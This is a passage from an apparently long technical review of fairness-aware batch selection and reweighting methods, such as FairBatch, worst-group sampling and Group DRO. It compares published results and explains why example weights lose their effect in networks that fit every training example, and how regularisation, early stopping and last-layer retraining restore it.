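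The reported spread over the ten seeds is small, usually under one point for the ordinary models and for FairBatch's equal-opportunity results. But the seeds seem to have changed only the training, not the test set. On the synthetic data, the accuracy of ordinary training had a spread of 0.0 points, whereas drawing a new test set of 1,000 examples each time would have moved the accuracy by about one point. The COMPAS test set has only about 1,056 people. If 100 of them were women with a positive label, the share of them that a model correctly identified could shift by about 5 points depending on which women were sampled. A shift of that size cannot explain a fall in the gap from 23.9 to 2.2, but it makes the ranking of methods with similar gaps unreliable.

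### How the rivals did

On this evidence, Roh and colleagues concluded in 2021 that FairBatch was on a par with the best methods of the time, or better, in accuracy, fairness and speed. They had compared it with six other fairness methods, and in several tests a rival did at least as well on the gap:

- Label bias correction, which retrains the whole model repeatedly with new example weights, tied with FairBatch on AdultCensus for equal opportunity, at 1.1 points. For equalised odds it reached 2.7 points and FairBatch 3.6.
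- Adversarial debiasing, which trains a model so that its predictions reveal little about gender, reached 3.3 points in the same equalised-odds test.
- A fairness constraint got the equal-opportunity gap on the synthetic data down to 0.7 points, below FairBatch's 1.2.
- For equalised odds on the synthetic data, FairBatch tied with fixed reweighing for the largest remaining gap of any fairness method.

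FairBatch had a clearer advantage in speed over the methods that train many models. In the equal-opportunity tests, label bias correction took 12 to 40 times as long as FairBatch, and AdaFair took 17 to 72 times as long. Compared with ordinary training, FairBatch was slightly faster on the synthetic data and twice as fast on COMPAS, because it needed fewer epochs. On AdultCensus, however, it took 47 seconds, while ordinary training took 23.

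Cutting, the simplest competing method, discards examples from the larger group until both groups are the same size. On the synthetic data, it reduced the equal-opportunity gap from 11.5 to 2.8 points. On AdultCensus, the equal-opportunity gap was still 5.4 points after cutting, and the demographic-parity gap barely changed, from 12.5 to 12.3. Equalizing the numbers of women and men does not equalize their base rates or make the task easier for either group. *Fair Classification by Loss Balancing via Fairness-Aware Batch Sampling* (2023) also argues that balancing sample sizes is not enough.

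Fixed reweighing reduced the equal opportunity gap on COMPAS from 23.9 to 13.7 points and raised accuracy slightly, to 68.5%. On AdultCensus, however, it widened the gap from 5.4 to 13.4 points.

This is probably because its weights are designed to reduce the gap in demographic parity instead, which did fall on AdultCensus, from 12.5 to 5.2 points. When base rates differ, reducing one gap can widen the other. Suppose a model in the running example finds 80% of the positives in each gender, with no false positives. It has no gap in equal opportunity, but it marks 16% of women and 48% of men as positive, a 32-point gap in demographic parity. If it instead finds all the positive women and only 60% of the positive men, the gap in demographic parity halves to 16 points, but the gap in equal opportunity grows to 40.

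Roh and colleagues report the size of each gap but not its direction, so readers cannot confirm from their figures that reweighing overshot in this way. The comparison also favoured FairBatch, because they trained a separate FairBatch model for each fairness measure, while reweighing uses the same weights for every measure.

### Fine-tuning networks on photographs of faces

The only deep networks in the FairBatch paper were two image-recognition models, ResNet18 and GoogLeNet. Roh and colleagues fine-tuned them on UTKFace, a set of 23,708 photographs of faces. Race was the sensitive attribute, and equalised odds was the fairness measure.

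When the networks sorted people into four age bands, FairBatch lowered the gap from 31.1 to 22.0 points for ResNet18 and from 29.4 to 20.2 for GoogLeNet. Cutting lowered it further, to 13.9 and 16.8, but greatly reduced accuracy. In a second task, predicting gender, ResNet18's accuracy was 89.3% originally, 89.4% with FairBatch and 59.2% with Cutting.

Cutting was the only competing method in these tests. Roh and colleagues explain that they wanted to show how easily FairBatch could improve an existing network, having already compared it with stronger methods on logistic regression. In 2021, then, the evidence on deep networks came from one dataset and a comparison with one weak method, and the age predictions still had gaps of 20 points or more.

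### Worst-group sampling with simple models

Abernethy and colleagues also tested mostly linear models. With data on 1,885 people, they predicted whether someone had used cannabis in the past decade, grouping people first by country and then by gender. With data on 1,994 communities, they predicted crime rates, grouping the communities by majority race. Sampling from the worst group lowered that group's loss and error compared with ordinary training, but typically raised the loss and error of other groups. In the gender test, for example, error fell for women and rose for men.

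For these two datasets, the researchers used all the records for training, finding the worst group and reporting the results. The tests therefore show that the program can reach its objective on its training data, but they are not evidence of how it would perform on new people.

A third dataset, with 101,766 hospital records of patients with diabetes, allowed a test on held-out data. Abernethy and colleagues divided the records equally into training, validation and test sets. The task was to predict readmission, with age bands as the groups. On the test set, worst-group sampling reduced both loss and error for the two oldest groups. There was little room for improvement, because the full range of trade-offs between performance on the worst group and on the whole population was very small.

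They repeated this test with a neural network with two hidden layers of 10 and 5 units. The worst group's loss and error improved again. This was encouraging because the proof does not cover such a network, but the network is far smaller than ResNet18.

On COMPAS, with four racial groups, the faster reweighting method put all its weight on African-Americans within a few hundred steps because the model kept performing worst on that group.

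Abernethy and colleagues found that their sampler reached losses and errors similar to those of an earlier method by Diana and colleagues and, where they could run it, a method by Martinez and colleagues. All three methods pursue the same objective. The practical difference is that the sampler takes one gradient step per round, while the other two retrain a model.

### Worst-group sampling with image networks

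Shekhar and colleagues tested their sampler on small image networks with at most two layers of image filters. They compared it with drawing equal numbers from every group, drawing groups in their natural proportions, and a greedy version that always picks the group with the highest measured loss. The table gives accuracy for the worst group.

| Dataset | Groups | Their sampler | Greedy | Equal shares | Natural proportions |
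|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UTKFace | Five ethnicities | 94.6% | 94.6% | 91.9% | 93.3% |
| FashionMNIST | Five pairs of clothing types | 93.6% | 92.4% | 89.3% | 89.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | Five pairs of animals or vehicles | 74.3% | 74.2% | 72.6% | 72.6% |
| Adult | Gender combined with white or non-white | 80.1% | 80.0% | 79.8% | 79.7% |
| German | Gender | 72.1% | 71.3% | 71.6% | 71.5% |

The last two rows show results for logistic regressions on tabular data, and the Adult row uses the same census source as the FairBatch tests. The sampler gained almost nothing on Adult because the worst group, white men, already made up 63% of the data and was close to the best accuracy a logistic regression could reach. Adaptive sampling was well ahead of equal shares early on, when few examples had arrived. German is a credit dataset with only 1,000 records, and its results vary by about 3.5 points depending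 on which records are in the test set, so the differences in that row mean little.

On UTKFace, the task was to predict gender. The model was least accurate for Asian people, who made up 14% of the data. The adaptive sampler did 2.7 points better than sampling every group equally and 1.3 points better than keeping the dataset's natural proportions. Balancing the groups was therefore worse than leaving their proportions alone.

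The largest gain, 4.3 points, came in an experiment on clothing. Shekhar and colleagues treated each pair of clothing types as a group and trained one network to tell apart the two items in every pair. The sampler drew mostly from two pairs that look alike, T-shirts and shirts, and pullovers and coats. The experiment is a good check that the sampler finds the hard groups. But the researchers chose the pairs so that some would be hard and others easy, and groups of people may not differ so clearly in difficulty.

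Shekhar and colleagues also compared their sampler with one from an earlier version of Abernethy and colleagues' paper, which picks a group at random with probability $\varepsilon$ and otherwise picks the group with the highest loss. After tuning, the two methods reached similar worst-group errors, but Abernethy and colleagues' sampler was more sensitive to tuning. With two groups and $\varepsilon=0.5$, random picks alone give each group a quarter of the draws in the long run, so the sampler can't reach the best mix in the example where that mix contains about 23% of the easier group. In the same example, Shekhar and colleagues set their own exploration parameter ten times too high, and their sampler still approached the best mix.

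Even the plain greedy version did nearly as well in most rows of the table, but its results varied more between runs. On UTKFace, the spread was 1.2 points instead of 0.3.

### Choosing whose movements to record

In a more recent experiment, Kumar, Zhang and colleagues (2025) also chose between groups during data collection. In *Mind the Gaps*, they studied models that predict where people will go next from their phones' location records. They counted a prediction as correct if the person visited at least one of the model's top 20 places within a week. In an audit of 4.9 million users in Texas, they estimated that accuracy was 39.0% for white users and 33.5% for Black users.

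To narrow such gaps, their program adds 1,000 users to the training set in each round. It selects users from group $g$ with a weight proportional to

$$[z_g(x_g+1)]^{-\beta},$$

where $z_g$ is the model's current accuracy for the group, $x_g$ is the number of its users already in the training set, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the program favours groups with low accuracy or few users. At $\beta=0$, every user has the same chance.

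Kumar and colleagues tested this in one county with two models: MetaPath2Vec, which learns from a network of users and places, and a transformer, the type of network behind modern language models. The final accuracies were:

| Group | MetaPath2Vec, β = 0 | MetaPath2Vec, β = 100 | Transformer, β = 0 | Transformer, β = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 52.6% | 52.3% | 29.9% | 29.7% |
| Hispanic | 48.8% | 49.3% | 27.9% | 28.0% |
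| Asian | 45.0% | 47.4% | 23.8% | 24.2% |
| Black | 46.4% | 48.1% | 24.8% | 25.0% |
| All users | 50.1% | 50.5% | 28.1% | 28.1% |
| Sum of the gaps between all pairs | 25.2 | 15.8 | 21.2 | 19.6 |

With MetaPath2Vec, the summed gaps fell by 37%, and the gap between the best and worst groups fell from 7.6 to 4.9 points. Accuracy rose for three groups and dropped by 0.3 points for white users. With the transformer, the summed gaps fell by only 8%. The reductions were larger in early rounds, up to 50% with MetaPath2Vec and 30% with the transformer, so the method helps most when data are scarce.

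It is less clear that the program has to adapt to get these results. At $\beta=100$, a 5% difference in the product $z_g(x_g+1)$ makes one group's weight about 130 times another's, so the program nearly always picks the group with the lowest product. This pushes the products towards equality. With MetaPath2Vec's final accuracies, they would be equal when each group supplied between 23.5% and 26% of the users, assuming that no group ran out. That is almost the same as fixed equal shares, the natural baseline, but Kumar and colleagues compare different values of $\beta$ instead.

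The group labels are also guesses, because the phone data do not include race. Kumar and colleagues sorted users into four clusters by how they moved, and made the size of each cluster match a racial group's share in the census. They acknowledge that this is no substitute for knowing people's race. A smaller gap between clusters means a smaller gap between races only if the clusters correspond to races.

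### FairBatch as someone else's baseline

*Fair Bayesian Data Selection via Generalized Discrepancy Measures* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025), presented at AAAI 2026, compares FairBatch with a new method that learns a weight for each training example and pulls the models for different groups towards a common centre. The researchers trained image networks to predict gender from faces, after corrupting some of the training labels in a way that depended on the group. Each table cell gives accuracy, followed by the equal-opportunity gap in points.

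| Dataset | Label corruption | Ordinary training | FairBatch | Their method, Wasserstein version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UTKFace | 0.2 | 84.8%, 8.8 | 80.3%, 12.3 | 85.1%, 11.6 |
| UTKFace | 0.4 | 77.0%, 29.1 | 72.1%, 29.4 | 78.7%, 30.9 |
| LFW-A | 0.2 | 88.4%, 4.1 | 88.9%, 5.1 | 90.2%, 4.2 |
| LFW-A | 0.4 | 82.1%, 19.2 | 78.0%, 18.2 | 85.9%, 5.2 |
| FairFace | 0.2 | 71.6%, 19.8 | 68.5%, 16.8 | 71.8%, 16.5 |
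| FairFace | 0.4 | 65.6%, 40.2 | 62.9%, 35.7 | 66.2%, 35.0 |

FairBatch was less accurate than ordinary training in five of the six settings and narrowed the gap between groups in only three. On FairFace it narrowed the gap by 3.0 and 4.5 points but lost about 3 points of accuracy. On UTKFace it lost accuracy without narrowing the gap.

That result is much worse than in the original paper, where FairBatch kept its accuracy on the same dataset with the same sensitive attribute and prediction task. The corrupted labels may account for much of the difference, because they distort the losses that FairBatch uses to set its batches. The results are also noisy. Zhang and colleagues ran each test three times, and on UTKFace with the milder corruption, FairBatch's gap had a spread of 6.9 points, more than the difference between its gap and ordinary training's.

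Zhang and colleagues' method used an extra, small set of examples with fair labels to guide the weights. When they replaced these examples on LFW-A with guesses from CLIP, an existing image model, the gap under the heavier corruption rose from 5.2 to 9.5 points, still about half of FairBatch's. On UTKFace with the milder corruption, ordinary training had a smaller gap in equal opportunity than any version of their method, although they write that it consistently outperforms the others in fairness and accuracy.

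In all these experiments, the inventors of a method also set up the rivals they compared it with. Roh and colleagues tuned every method by cross-validation, but they also removed a term from adversarial debiasing to make it more stable and wrote their own extensions of AdaFair for two of the three measures. Zhang and colleagues used a consistent setup for all methods, which may not have been the best for each. In the diabetes test by Abernethy and colleagues, the setup made a large difference. Their logistic regression used a regularisation strength of $10^{-6}$. At that setting, the rival method by Diana and colleagues fitted the training data but did far worse on the test set. When they raised the rival's setting to $10^{-4}$, the two methods performed about equally well.

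## Networks that fit every training example

In the diabetes test, a rival method fitted the training data and then did far worse on new patients. Large networks can go further and fit every training example, which researchers call interpolation. In the running example, such a network would find all 100 positive women and all 300 positive men in the training data. Its training gap in equal opportunity would be zero, even if it missed 30% of the positive women and 10% of the positive men in unseen data. This is fairness overfitting, where a small gap on the training data grows on unseen data.

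The strongest theoretical objection to adaptive batch selection comes from Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*. They proved that, under certain conditions, networks that fit every training example make almost the same predictions whatever weights the examples had during training.

### Why the weights stop mattering

Zhai and colleagues study every method that, at step $t$, takes a gradient step on a weighted loss

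$$\sum_{i=1}^n q_i^{(t)}\,\ell_i,$$

where the weights $q_i^{(t)}$ add up to 1 and may change at every step. They call this class generalised reweighting. It includes ordinary training, where every weight is $1/n$, and Group DRO, which keeps raising the weights of groups with high losses. A sampler fits the definition too, because drawing a batch of $b$ examples gives each of them a weight of $1/b$ and everyone else a weight of zero.

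The simplest case is a linear model, which predicts $\theta\cdot x$ for an input $x$. Suppose there are two training examples, $x_1=(1,0,1)$ with label 1 and $x_2=(0,1,1)$ with label 0. The loss is half the squared error, and the model's parameters $\theta$ start at zero. A step of size $\eta$ changes $\theta$ by

$$-\eta\left[q_1(\theta\cdot x_1-1)\,x_1+q_2(\theta\cdot x_2-0)\,x_2\right].$$

Whatever the weights are, this is a multiple of $x_1$ plus a multiple of $x_2$. So $\theta$ always has the form

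$$a\,(1,0,1)+b\,(0,1,1)=(a,\;b,\;a+b).$$

Fitting the first example requires $2a+b=1$, and fitting the second requires $a+2b=0$. The only solution is $a=\tfrac23$ and $b=-\tfrac13$, so every run that fits both examples ends at $\left(\tfrac23,-\tfrac13,\tfrac13\right)$. The table shows three runs with a step size of 0.5.

| Weights on the two examples | After 1 step | After 10 steps | After 100 steps |
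|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | (0.25, 0, 0.25) | (0.64, −0.31, 0.33) | (0.67, −0.33, 0.33) |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | (0.45, 0, 0.45) | (0.57, −0.16, 0.41) | (0.67, −0.33, 0.33) |
| 0.1 and 0.9 | (0.05, 0, 0.05) | (0.35, −0.16, 0.19) | (0.67, −0.33, 0.33) |

For a new input $(0,0,1)$, each model's prediction is its third parameter. After ten steps the three models predict 0.33, 0.41 and 0.19, but after 100 steps they all predict 0.33.

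The same argument works for any number of examples, as long as no input is a linear combination of the others. *Contextures* (2025), which restates the result, assumes that the inputs have more dimensions than there are training examples. Zhai and colleagues checked the result with six images of handwritten digits, five zeros and a one, and a linear model with 784 parameters. Ordinary training, fixed weights and Group DRO all converged to the same parameters.

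Leaving an example out does change the result. If $x_2$ had a weight of zero throughout, the model would end at $(0.5,0,0.5)$ and predict 0.5 for $x_2$ instead of 0. The starting point also matters, because no update can change the component of $\theta$ along $(1,1,-1)$, which is perpendicular to both examples. A run that started at $(1,1,-1)$ would end at $\left(\tfrac53,\tfrac23,-\tfrac23\right)$. This is why Zhai and colleagues suggest pretraining on large datasets, which gives a network a better starting point.

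### From linear models to wide networks

Zhai and colleagues extend the result to networks with hidden layers, under these conditions:

- The loss is the squared error, and the step size is small.
- Each example's weight settles at a fixed value above zero.
- The layers are fully connected and very wide, with smooth activation functions, and the last layer's weights start at zero.
- Both networks start from the same parameters, and training continues indefinitely.

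They also require the network's starting gradients on the training examples to be linearly independent, as the inputs were in the linear case. If the hidden layers have width $d$, then for any new input of length at most 1, the predictions of the reweighted and ordinary networks eventually differ by at most a constant times $d^{-1/4}$, with high probability. Making the layers 16 times wider halves this bound.

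The proof works because the parameters of a very wide network barely move during training. The network therefore behaves almost like a linear model,

$$f(x;\theta)\approx f(x;\theta_0)+(\theta-\theta_0)\cdot\nabla f(x;\theta_0),$$

in which the starting gradient $\nabla f(x;\theta_0)$ takes the place of the input. The argument from the two-example case then applies.

A penalty on the distance from the starting parameters can change where training ends, but a weak penalty makes little difference. If the training loss still falls below $\varepsilon$, the predictions stay within about a constant times $\sqrt\varepsilon$ of those from ordinary training. To make a larger difference, the penalty has to be strong enough to stop the network from fitting the training data.

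### Classification, and how long the fading takes

Classifiers usually train on the logistic (cross-entropy) loss, which has no lowest point. Once a model classifies every training example correctly, making its scores more extreme always lowers the loss further, so its parameters grow without limit.

A classifier on a line shows why example weights fade here as well. It has one negative example at $-1$ and one positive example at $+1$, gives position $x$ the score $wx+b$, and predicts "positive" when the score is above zero. The positive example counts ten times as much. Take the exponential loss, which behaves like the logistic loss when scores are large. The total is then

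$$10\,e^{-(w+b)}+e^{-(w-b)}.$$

For any $w$, the best $b$ is $\tfrac12\ln 10\approx1.15$, which puts the boundary between the two predictions at $-1.15/w$. As $w$ increases from 2 to 20, the boundary moves from $-0.58$, far on the negative side, to $-0.06$, almost exactly halfway between the two examples.

The halfway point is the maximum-margin boundary, which is as far as possible from the nearest examples. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) had analysed this effect for fixed weights. Zhai and colleagues proved that a linear classifier converges to the maximum-margin boundary even if the weights change during training, as long as they settle at positive values. For wide networks with this loss, their result covers only training with a penalty. If the penalty is too weak to prevent a low training loss, the reweighted network makes the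 same decision as a maximum-margin network wherever the maximum-margin network is confident enough.

In practice, training may stop long before the effect of the weights fades. In the example on a line, $e^w$ grows roughly in proportion to the number of steps, so reaching $w=20$ takes tens of millions of times as many steps as reaching $w=2$. *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early* (2026) raises this objection to theories based on the maximum margin, noting that convergence is exponentially slow even in linear models.

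A different loss can also keep the weights effective. *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (2021) proposes losses that shrink as a power of the score instead of exponentially. If the loss in the example is one over the score in the correct direction, the total becomes

$$\frac{10}{w+b}+\frac{1}{w-b},$$

and the best boundary is at $-0.52$ however large $w$ gets. Another option is to change the scores themselves. In a logistic regression test, *The Pitfalls of Memorization* (2024) found that reweighting altered only the path of training, whereas adding a shift in proportion to the scores produced a different final classifier.

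### Which conditions adaptive batch selection meets

FairBatch does not meet the condition that the weights settle, because its fixed step size keeps $\lambda$ moving up and down. This does little to exempt it from the result, since the argument for linear models with squared loss requires only that the training error reach zero. The condition that weights stay above zero matters more. When $\lambda$ reaches its upper limit of 0.40 in the running example, FairBatch stops drawing positive men, and a worst-group sampler can also permanently stop drawing from a group. The result does not apply in those cases, but the network is then training without one of the groups.

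FairBatch's best results most clearly fall outside the theorem's condition that the model fits every training example. Roh and colleagues mostly used logistic regressions, which were too simple to do this and so could shift their mistakes between groups. The results are therefore compatible with the theorem, but they are weak evidence about large networks. The theorem also does not strictly cover the networks that people use for images, which have other kinds of layers and are trained for only a limited time. *Reweighting Improves Conditional Risk Bounds* (2025) reports that well-chosen weights can improve the guaranteed accuracy in selected regions of the data, a question that Zhai and colleagues' comparison of end points does not address.

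Once a network fits the training examples in every group, the gap measured on those examples is also no longer a useful guide for adjusting batches. Suppose the mean loss is 0.0002 for women with positive labels and 0.0001 for men with positive labels. FairBatch adjusts according to which loss is higher, regardless of the size of the gap, so it would raise the women's sampling rate by a full step, just as it would if the losses were 0.30 and 0.10. If it required a minimum gap larger than 0.0001, it would make no change. In either case, its response would not depend on how the network treats people outside the training data.

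Demographic parity is an exception, because a network that classifies all 1,000 people correctly still has a 40-point gap. FairBatch would keep lowering the share of the batch made up of women with negative labels. With a step of 0.01, that share would fall from 0.40 to zero in 40 updates. Until then, the network could keep classifying everyone correctly, and the gap could stay at 40 points.

Measuring losses on separate data, as Shekhar and colleagues do, would again show which group is worse off. But that alone would not restore the effect of the weights. If the program found that women were worse off and drew their examples more often, the network would already fit those examples.

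### Weights that fade, and regularisation that brings them back

The main experiments date from 2018 to 2022 and used networks that are small by current standards. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs, using 5,000 photographs of each. They weighted one class up to 256 times as heavily as the other. Early in training, the networks predicted the more heavily weighted class much more often. After 1,000 epochs, the share of test images they classified as dogs no longer depended clearly on the weights.

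The effect of weighting faded slowly. Some image networks needed up to 200 epochs for their test accuracy to stabilise. BERT, a language model, needed more than 100 epochs on a task of spotting paraphrases, although developers typically fine-tune it for three or four. Someone who trains for the usual number of epochs may therefore still see an effect. Byrd and Lipton weighted labels rather than demographic groups, but the theory applies to both.

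Byrd and Lipton also found that a penalty on large parameters (an L2 penalty) restored part of the effect, while dropout, another common form of regularisation, did not. This fits the explanation above, because an L2 penalty stops the scores from growing without limit and dropout does not. In networks with batch normalisation, which rescales the signals between layers, some effect remained even after 1,000 epochs, and they could not fully explain this. They object to using the L2 penalty as a remedy because a developer who wants a certain weighting has to tune a setting with no obvious connection to it.

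Sagawa and colleagues tested regularisation with Group DRO on the hair-colour task and two others. In one, the network tells waterbirds from landbirds in images made by pasting photographs of birds onto backgrounds of water or land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images showed waterbirds on land. In the other, the network decides whether a second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither, and the groups depend on whether the second sentence contains a negation such as "never". The table gives worst-group accuracy on new data for ordinary training and for Group DRO.

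| Task | Standard settings | Strong L2 penalty | Early stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 60.0%, 76.9% | 21.3%, 84.6% | 6.7%, 86.0% |
| Hair colour | 41.1%, 41.1% | 37.8%, 86.7% | 25.0%, 88.3% |
| Sentence pairs | 65.7%, 66.4% | not reported | 66.0%, 77.7% |

With standard settings, ordinary training and Group DRO both fitted at least 99% of the worst group's training examples in every task, and Group DRO made almost no difference for hair colour or sentence pairs. The strong penalty, 1,000 to 10,000 times the usual one, prevented a perfect fit. Under ordinary training, the resulting errors were concentrated in the rare group. Training accuracy for the worst group of birds fell to 35.7%, compared with 97.5% under Group DRO. Regularisation alone therefore made the worst group's results worse, and Group DRO with standard settings mostly had no effect, so the two had to be combined. With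 early stopping, Group DRO's average accuracy was between 0.6 and 2.8 points lower than that of ordinary training.

On the bird task with standard settings, both networks fitted all the training data, yet Group DRO's accuracy on the worst group was 17 points higher, contrary to the simple theory. The image network used batch normalisation, so the gap may be the same lasting effect that Byrd and Lipton saw. On the sentence task, only early stopping helped, and a stronger penalty did not.

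A network can overfit small groups more than large ones, even with strong regularisation. In the bird task, Group DRO's accuracy was 15.4 points lower on test data than on training data for the smallest group, and 1.0 point lower for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore suggest adding $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss, where $n_g$ is the group's size and $C$ is a number the developer chooses. With $C=1$, a group of 56 would get an extra 0.13 and a group of 3,500 an extra 0.02, so the program would give the small group more weight than it would based on training loss alone.

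### Constraints that hold only on the training data

Fairness constraints can fail for the same reason. In *Technical Challenges for Training Fair Neural Networks* (2021), Cherepanova, Nanda and colleagues trained a network to detect five conditions in chest X-rays and penalised differences between women and men. They measured performance by the area under the curve (AUC), which is high when the network ranks patients with a condition above those without it. The table gives the gap in AUC between women and men, averaged over the five conditions.

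| Training method | Training images | Validation images | Test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.002 | 0.007 | 0.047 |
| Equal-loss penalty | 0.003 | 0.005 | 0.028 |
| Equalised-odds penalty | 0.002 | 0.007 | 0.087 |
| Demographic-parity penalty | 0.004 | 0.011 | 0.076 |
| Min-max training | 0.052 | 0.008 | 0.049 |

Cherepanova and colleagues conclude that penalties on training data can make a network less fair on test data. However, the test set had only 234 images, so a few X-rays could change the gaps between groups considerably. On the validation set, which had about 44,700 images, the gaps were small with every method. A safer conclusion is that the penalties had no gaps to reduce in the training data and had little effect on other data.

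Cherepanova and colleagues also tried applying the penalty to the validation images. The gap on those images rose slightly, from 0.007 to between 0.008 and 0.010, though it should have shrunk if the network had just overfitted the penalty. The result better fits their second explanation, that the penalties are poor substitutes for the difference in AUC.

Their face recognition experiment is stronger evidence of overfitting. To improve accuracy for women, they required a clearer separation between different women's faces during training. On new photographs of people from the training set, the gap in accuracy between men and women fell from 6.3 to 1.4 points. On photographs of 1,000 people who were not in the training set, the gap rose from 4.2 to 8.1 points, and accuracy for women dropped from 90.7% to 85.7%.

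### Larger networks

If fitting every training example is the problem, fairness methods should work better on networks too small to do so. *Fairness via In-Processing in the Over-parameterized Regime* (Veldanda, Brugere and colleagues, 2022) tested this with MinDiff, a penalty in Google's TensorFlow software that pushes the scores of women and men with positive labels towards the same distribution. The networks were trained to predict whether celebrities were blond and differed only in width. Those with a width of 11 or more could fit all the training data.

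| Width | Can fit all the data | Gap in miss rates, no penalty | Gap in miss rates, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | No | 48.8 | 37.1 |
| 9 | No | 44.8 | 42.4 |
| 13 | Yes | 42.8 | 43.1 |
| 64 | Yes | 42.5 | 41.6 |

The penalty clearly helped only the narrowest network. In the larger ones, the training gap reached zero after about 20,000 of the 48,000 steps, and from then on the penalty had no effect.

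Veldanda and colleagues then tried several remedies, including flooding, which replaces the training loss $L$ with $|L-b|+b$. When the loss drops below $b$, training pushes it back up, so the network never fits the data completely. To compare versions fairly, they adjusted each group's decision threshold until the gap was at most 10 points, and then measured the error. For the widest network, the error was 6.1% with the penalty alone and 4.7% with either early stopping or flooding added. The narrowest network's best result was 5.8%, so a large network was better with the right regularisation. But flooding barely helped on the bird photographs, so a developer would have to find out which remedy suits the data.

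Increasing model size can harm small groups even without a fairness penalty. In *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) found that enlarging a model beyond the point of zero training error could improve average accuracy on new data while increasing error for minority groups. They argue that training favours solutions that memorise fewer examples. If a shortcut, such as judging a bird by its background, works for the majority, the model can use it and memorise only the few exceptions. Giving those exceptions more weight did not help, but discarding majority examples did, because a model using a shortcut that fails for half of the remaining data must still memorise many examples.

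Zhai and colleagues' theorem does not cover discarding examples, because discarding sets their weights to zero. Byrd and Lipton also found that discarding examples changed a network's predictions when weighting did not. However, discarding loses data. Drawing small groups more often avoids that loss, but *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) reports that worst-group accuracy can collapse during training when developers balance groups by repeating or weighting examples. This matters for adaptive samplers because they also repeat examples from small groups.

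### Measuring fairness overfitting

*Fairness Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Laakom, Chen and colleagues, 2025) defines fairness overfitting as the expected gap on new data minus the gap on the training data. On COMPAS, it occurred in ordinary training and in three methods with fairness penalties, especially when there was little data. Some penalties reduced it slightly, while others increased it, sometimes doubling it.

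For demographic parity, one version of their bound is

$$\text{overfitting}\le\sqrt{\frac n2\;\mathbb{E}\!\left[\left(\frac1{n_0+2}+\frac1{n_1+2}\right)^2\right]I},$$

where $n_0$ and $n_1$ are the numbers of training examples in the two groups and $n$ is their total. $I$ measures how much the trained parameters reveal about the inputs and sensitive attributes in the training data. A network that memorises people has a high $I$. For the same $I$ and 1,000 people, the bound is about 2.7 times as large with 900 men and 100 women as with 500 of each. For equalised odds, the bound depends on the smallest combination of group and label. In the running example that is the 100 positive women, even though there are as many women as men overall.

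This led Laakom and colleagues to use a simple form of fixed resampling, drawing half of every batch from each group. The table shows the demographic parity gap between women and men on new COMPAS data, in percentage points, for three kinds of penalty.

| Penalty on | Training examples | Usual batches | Half-and-half batches |
|---|---|---|---|
| The gap itself (DiffDP) | 250 | 5.6 | 4.2 |
| | 2,500 | 2.6 | 0.3 |
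| Statistical dependence on gender (HSIC) | 250 | 10.1 | 5.9 |
| | 2,500 | 9.8 | 0.8 |
| Information shared with gender (Prejudice Remover) | 250 | 12.8 | 10.6 |
| | 2,500 | 13.6 | 12.6 |

Each figure is an average over 1,050 runs. Half-and-half batches reduced the gap in every case. In one case it fell to about a twelfth of its size, but for Prejudice Remover with 2,500 examples it fell by only 7%. With 20,000 examples from the larger Adult dataset, the gap between women and men fell by about half with DiffDP and by nearly three quarters with the other two penalties.

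The experiment does not establish that balanced batches work by reducing overfitting. The bound depends on how many different people are in the training set, and drawing the same women more often adds no new people. Overfitting should also matter less as the data grow, yet for two of the three penalties, balancing helped more with 2,500 examples than with 250. Balanced batches more likely help by giving the penalty a better measurement of the gap, since measurements from small groups are noisy. All the methods in the table had a penalty. When Roh and colleagues balanced the numbers of women and men without one, the gap in demographic parity on AdultCensus barely changed.

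### Retraining only the last layer

A network's last layer combines the features that the earlier layers extract. Developers can train the whole network as usual, then freeze the earlier layers and retrain the last one on balanced data. If the last layer has far fewer parameters than there are examples, it usually cannot fit them all, so the sampling weights and the measured gap between groups remain useful.

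This works only if ordinary training has already produced useful features for the small group. Mao, Deng and colleagues (2023) tested this on the hair-colour task in *Last-Layer Fairness Fine-tuning is Simple and Effective for Neural Networks*. After ordinary training, their network classified only 26.8% of the worst group correctly. They cut out the hair from some of the pictures, placed it on a grey background, and retrained the last layer on 428 of these images, with equal numbers from each group. On the rest of these images, worst-group accuracy was 86.3%. A network whose earlier layers had trained on balanced data reached 82.7%. Ordinary training had produced the features for recognising blond hair, but the last layer had not used them well.

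Next, Mao and colleagues compared retraining only the last layer on ordinary photographs with training the whole network under a fairness penalty. They tested both methods on predicting hair colour and, with the UTKFace photographs, whether someone was over 35. The table gives the gap in equalised odds between women and men, in points, on training data and then on test data.

| Method | Hair colour | Age |
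|---|---|---|
| Whole network, with penalty | 0.0, 49.9 | 0.2, 14.1 |
| Last layer, unbalanced data | 30.8, 32.7 | 12.6, 15.2 |
| Last layer, balanced data | 10.0, 20.7 | 6.9, 10.4 |
| Last layer, balanced data and penalty | 3.1, 10.7 | 1.1, 2.6 |

The whole network met the constraint almost perfectly in training but had a gap of nearly 50 points on new photographs. Retraining the last layer with balanced data and a penalty cut this to 10.7 points. Accuracy, averaged to account for uncommon labels, fell from 91.4% to 89.2% for hair colour and from 80.4% to 78.1% for age. Some overfitting remained, as the test gap for hair colour was still more than three times the training gap.

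Giving every group equal weight is not necessarily best at this stage. *Thumb on the Scale* (Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar, 2025) shows that weighting still works when only the last layer is retrained, but that the right weights depend on how many parameters the layer has relative to the amount of data. *Optimizing importance weighting in the presence of sub-population shifts* (2024) also finds that the standard weights are often not optimal, because small groups give noisy estimates. Its procedure estimates better weights from the data, which generally improved last-layer retraining and made the results less sensitive to the strength of the regularisation.

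## Who gains and who loses when the data are rebalanced

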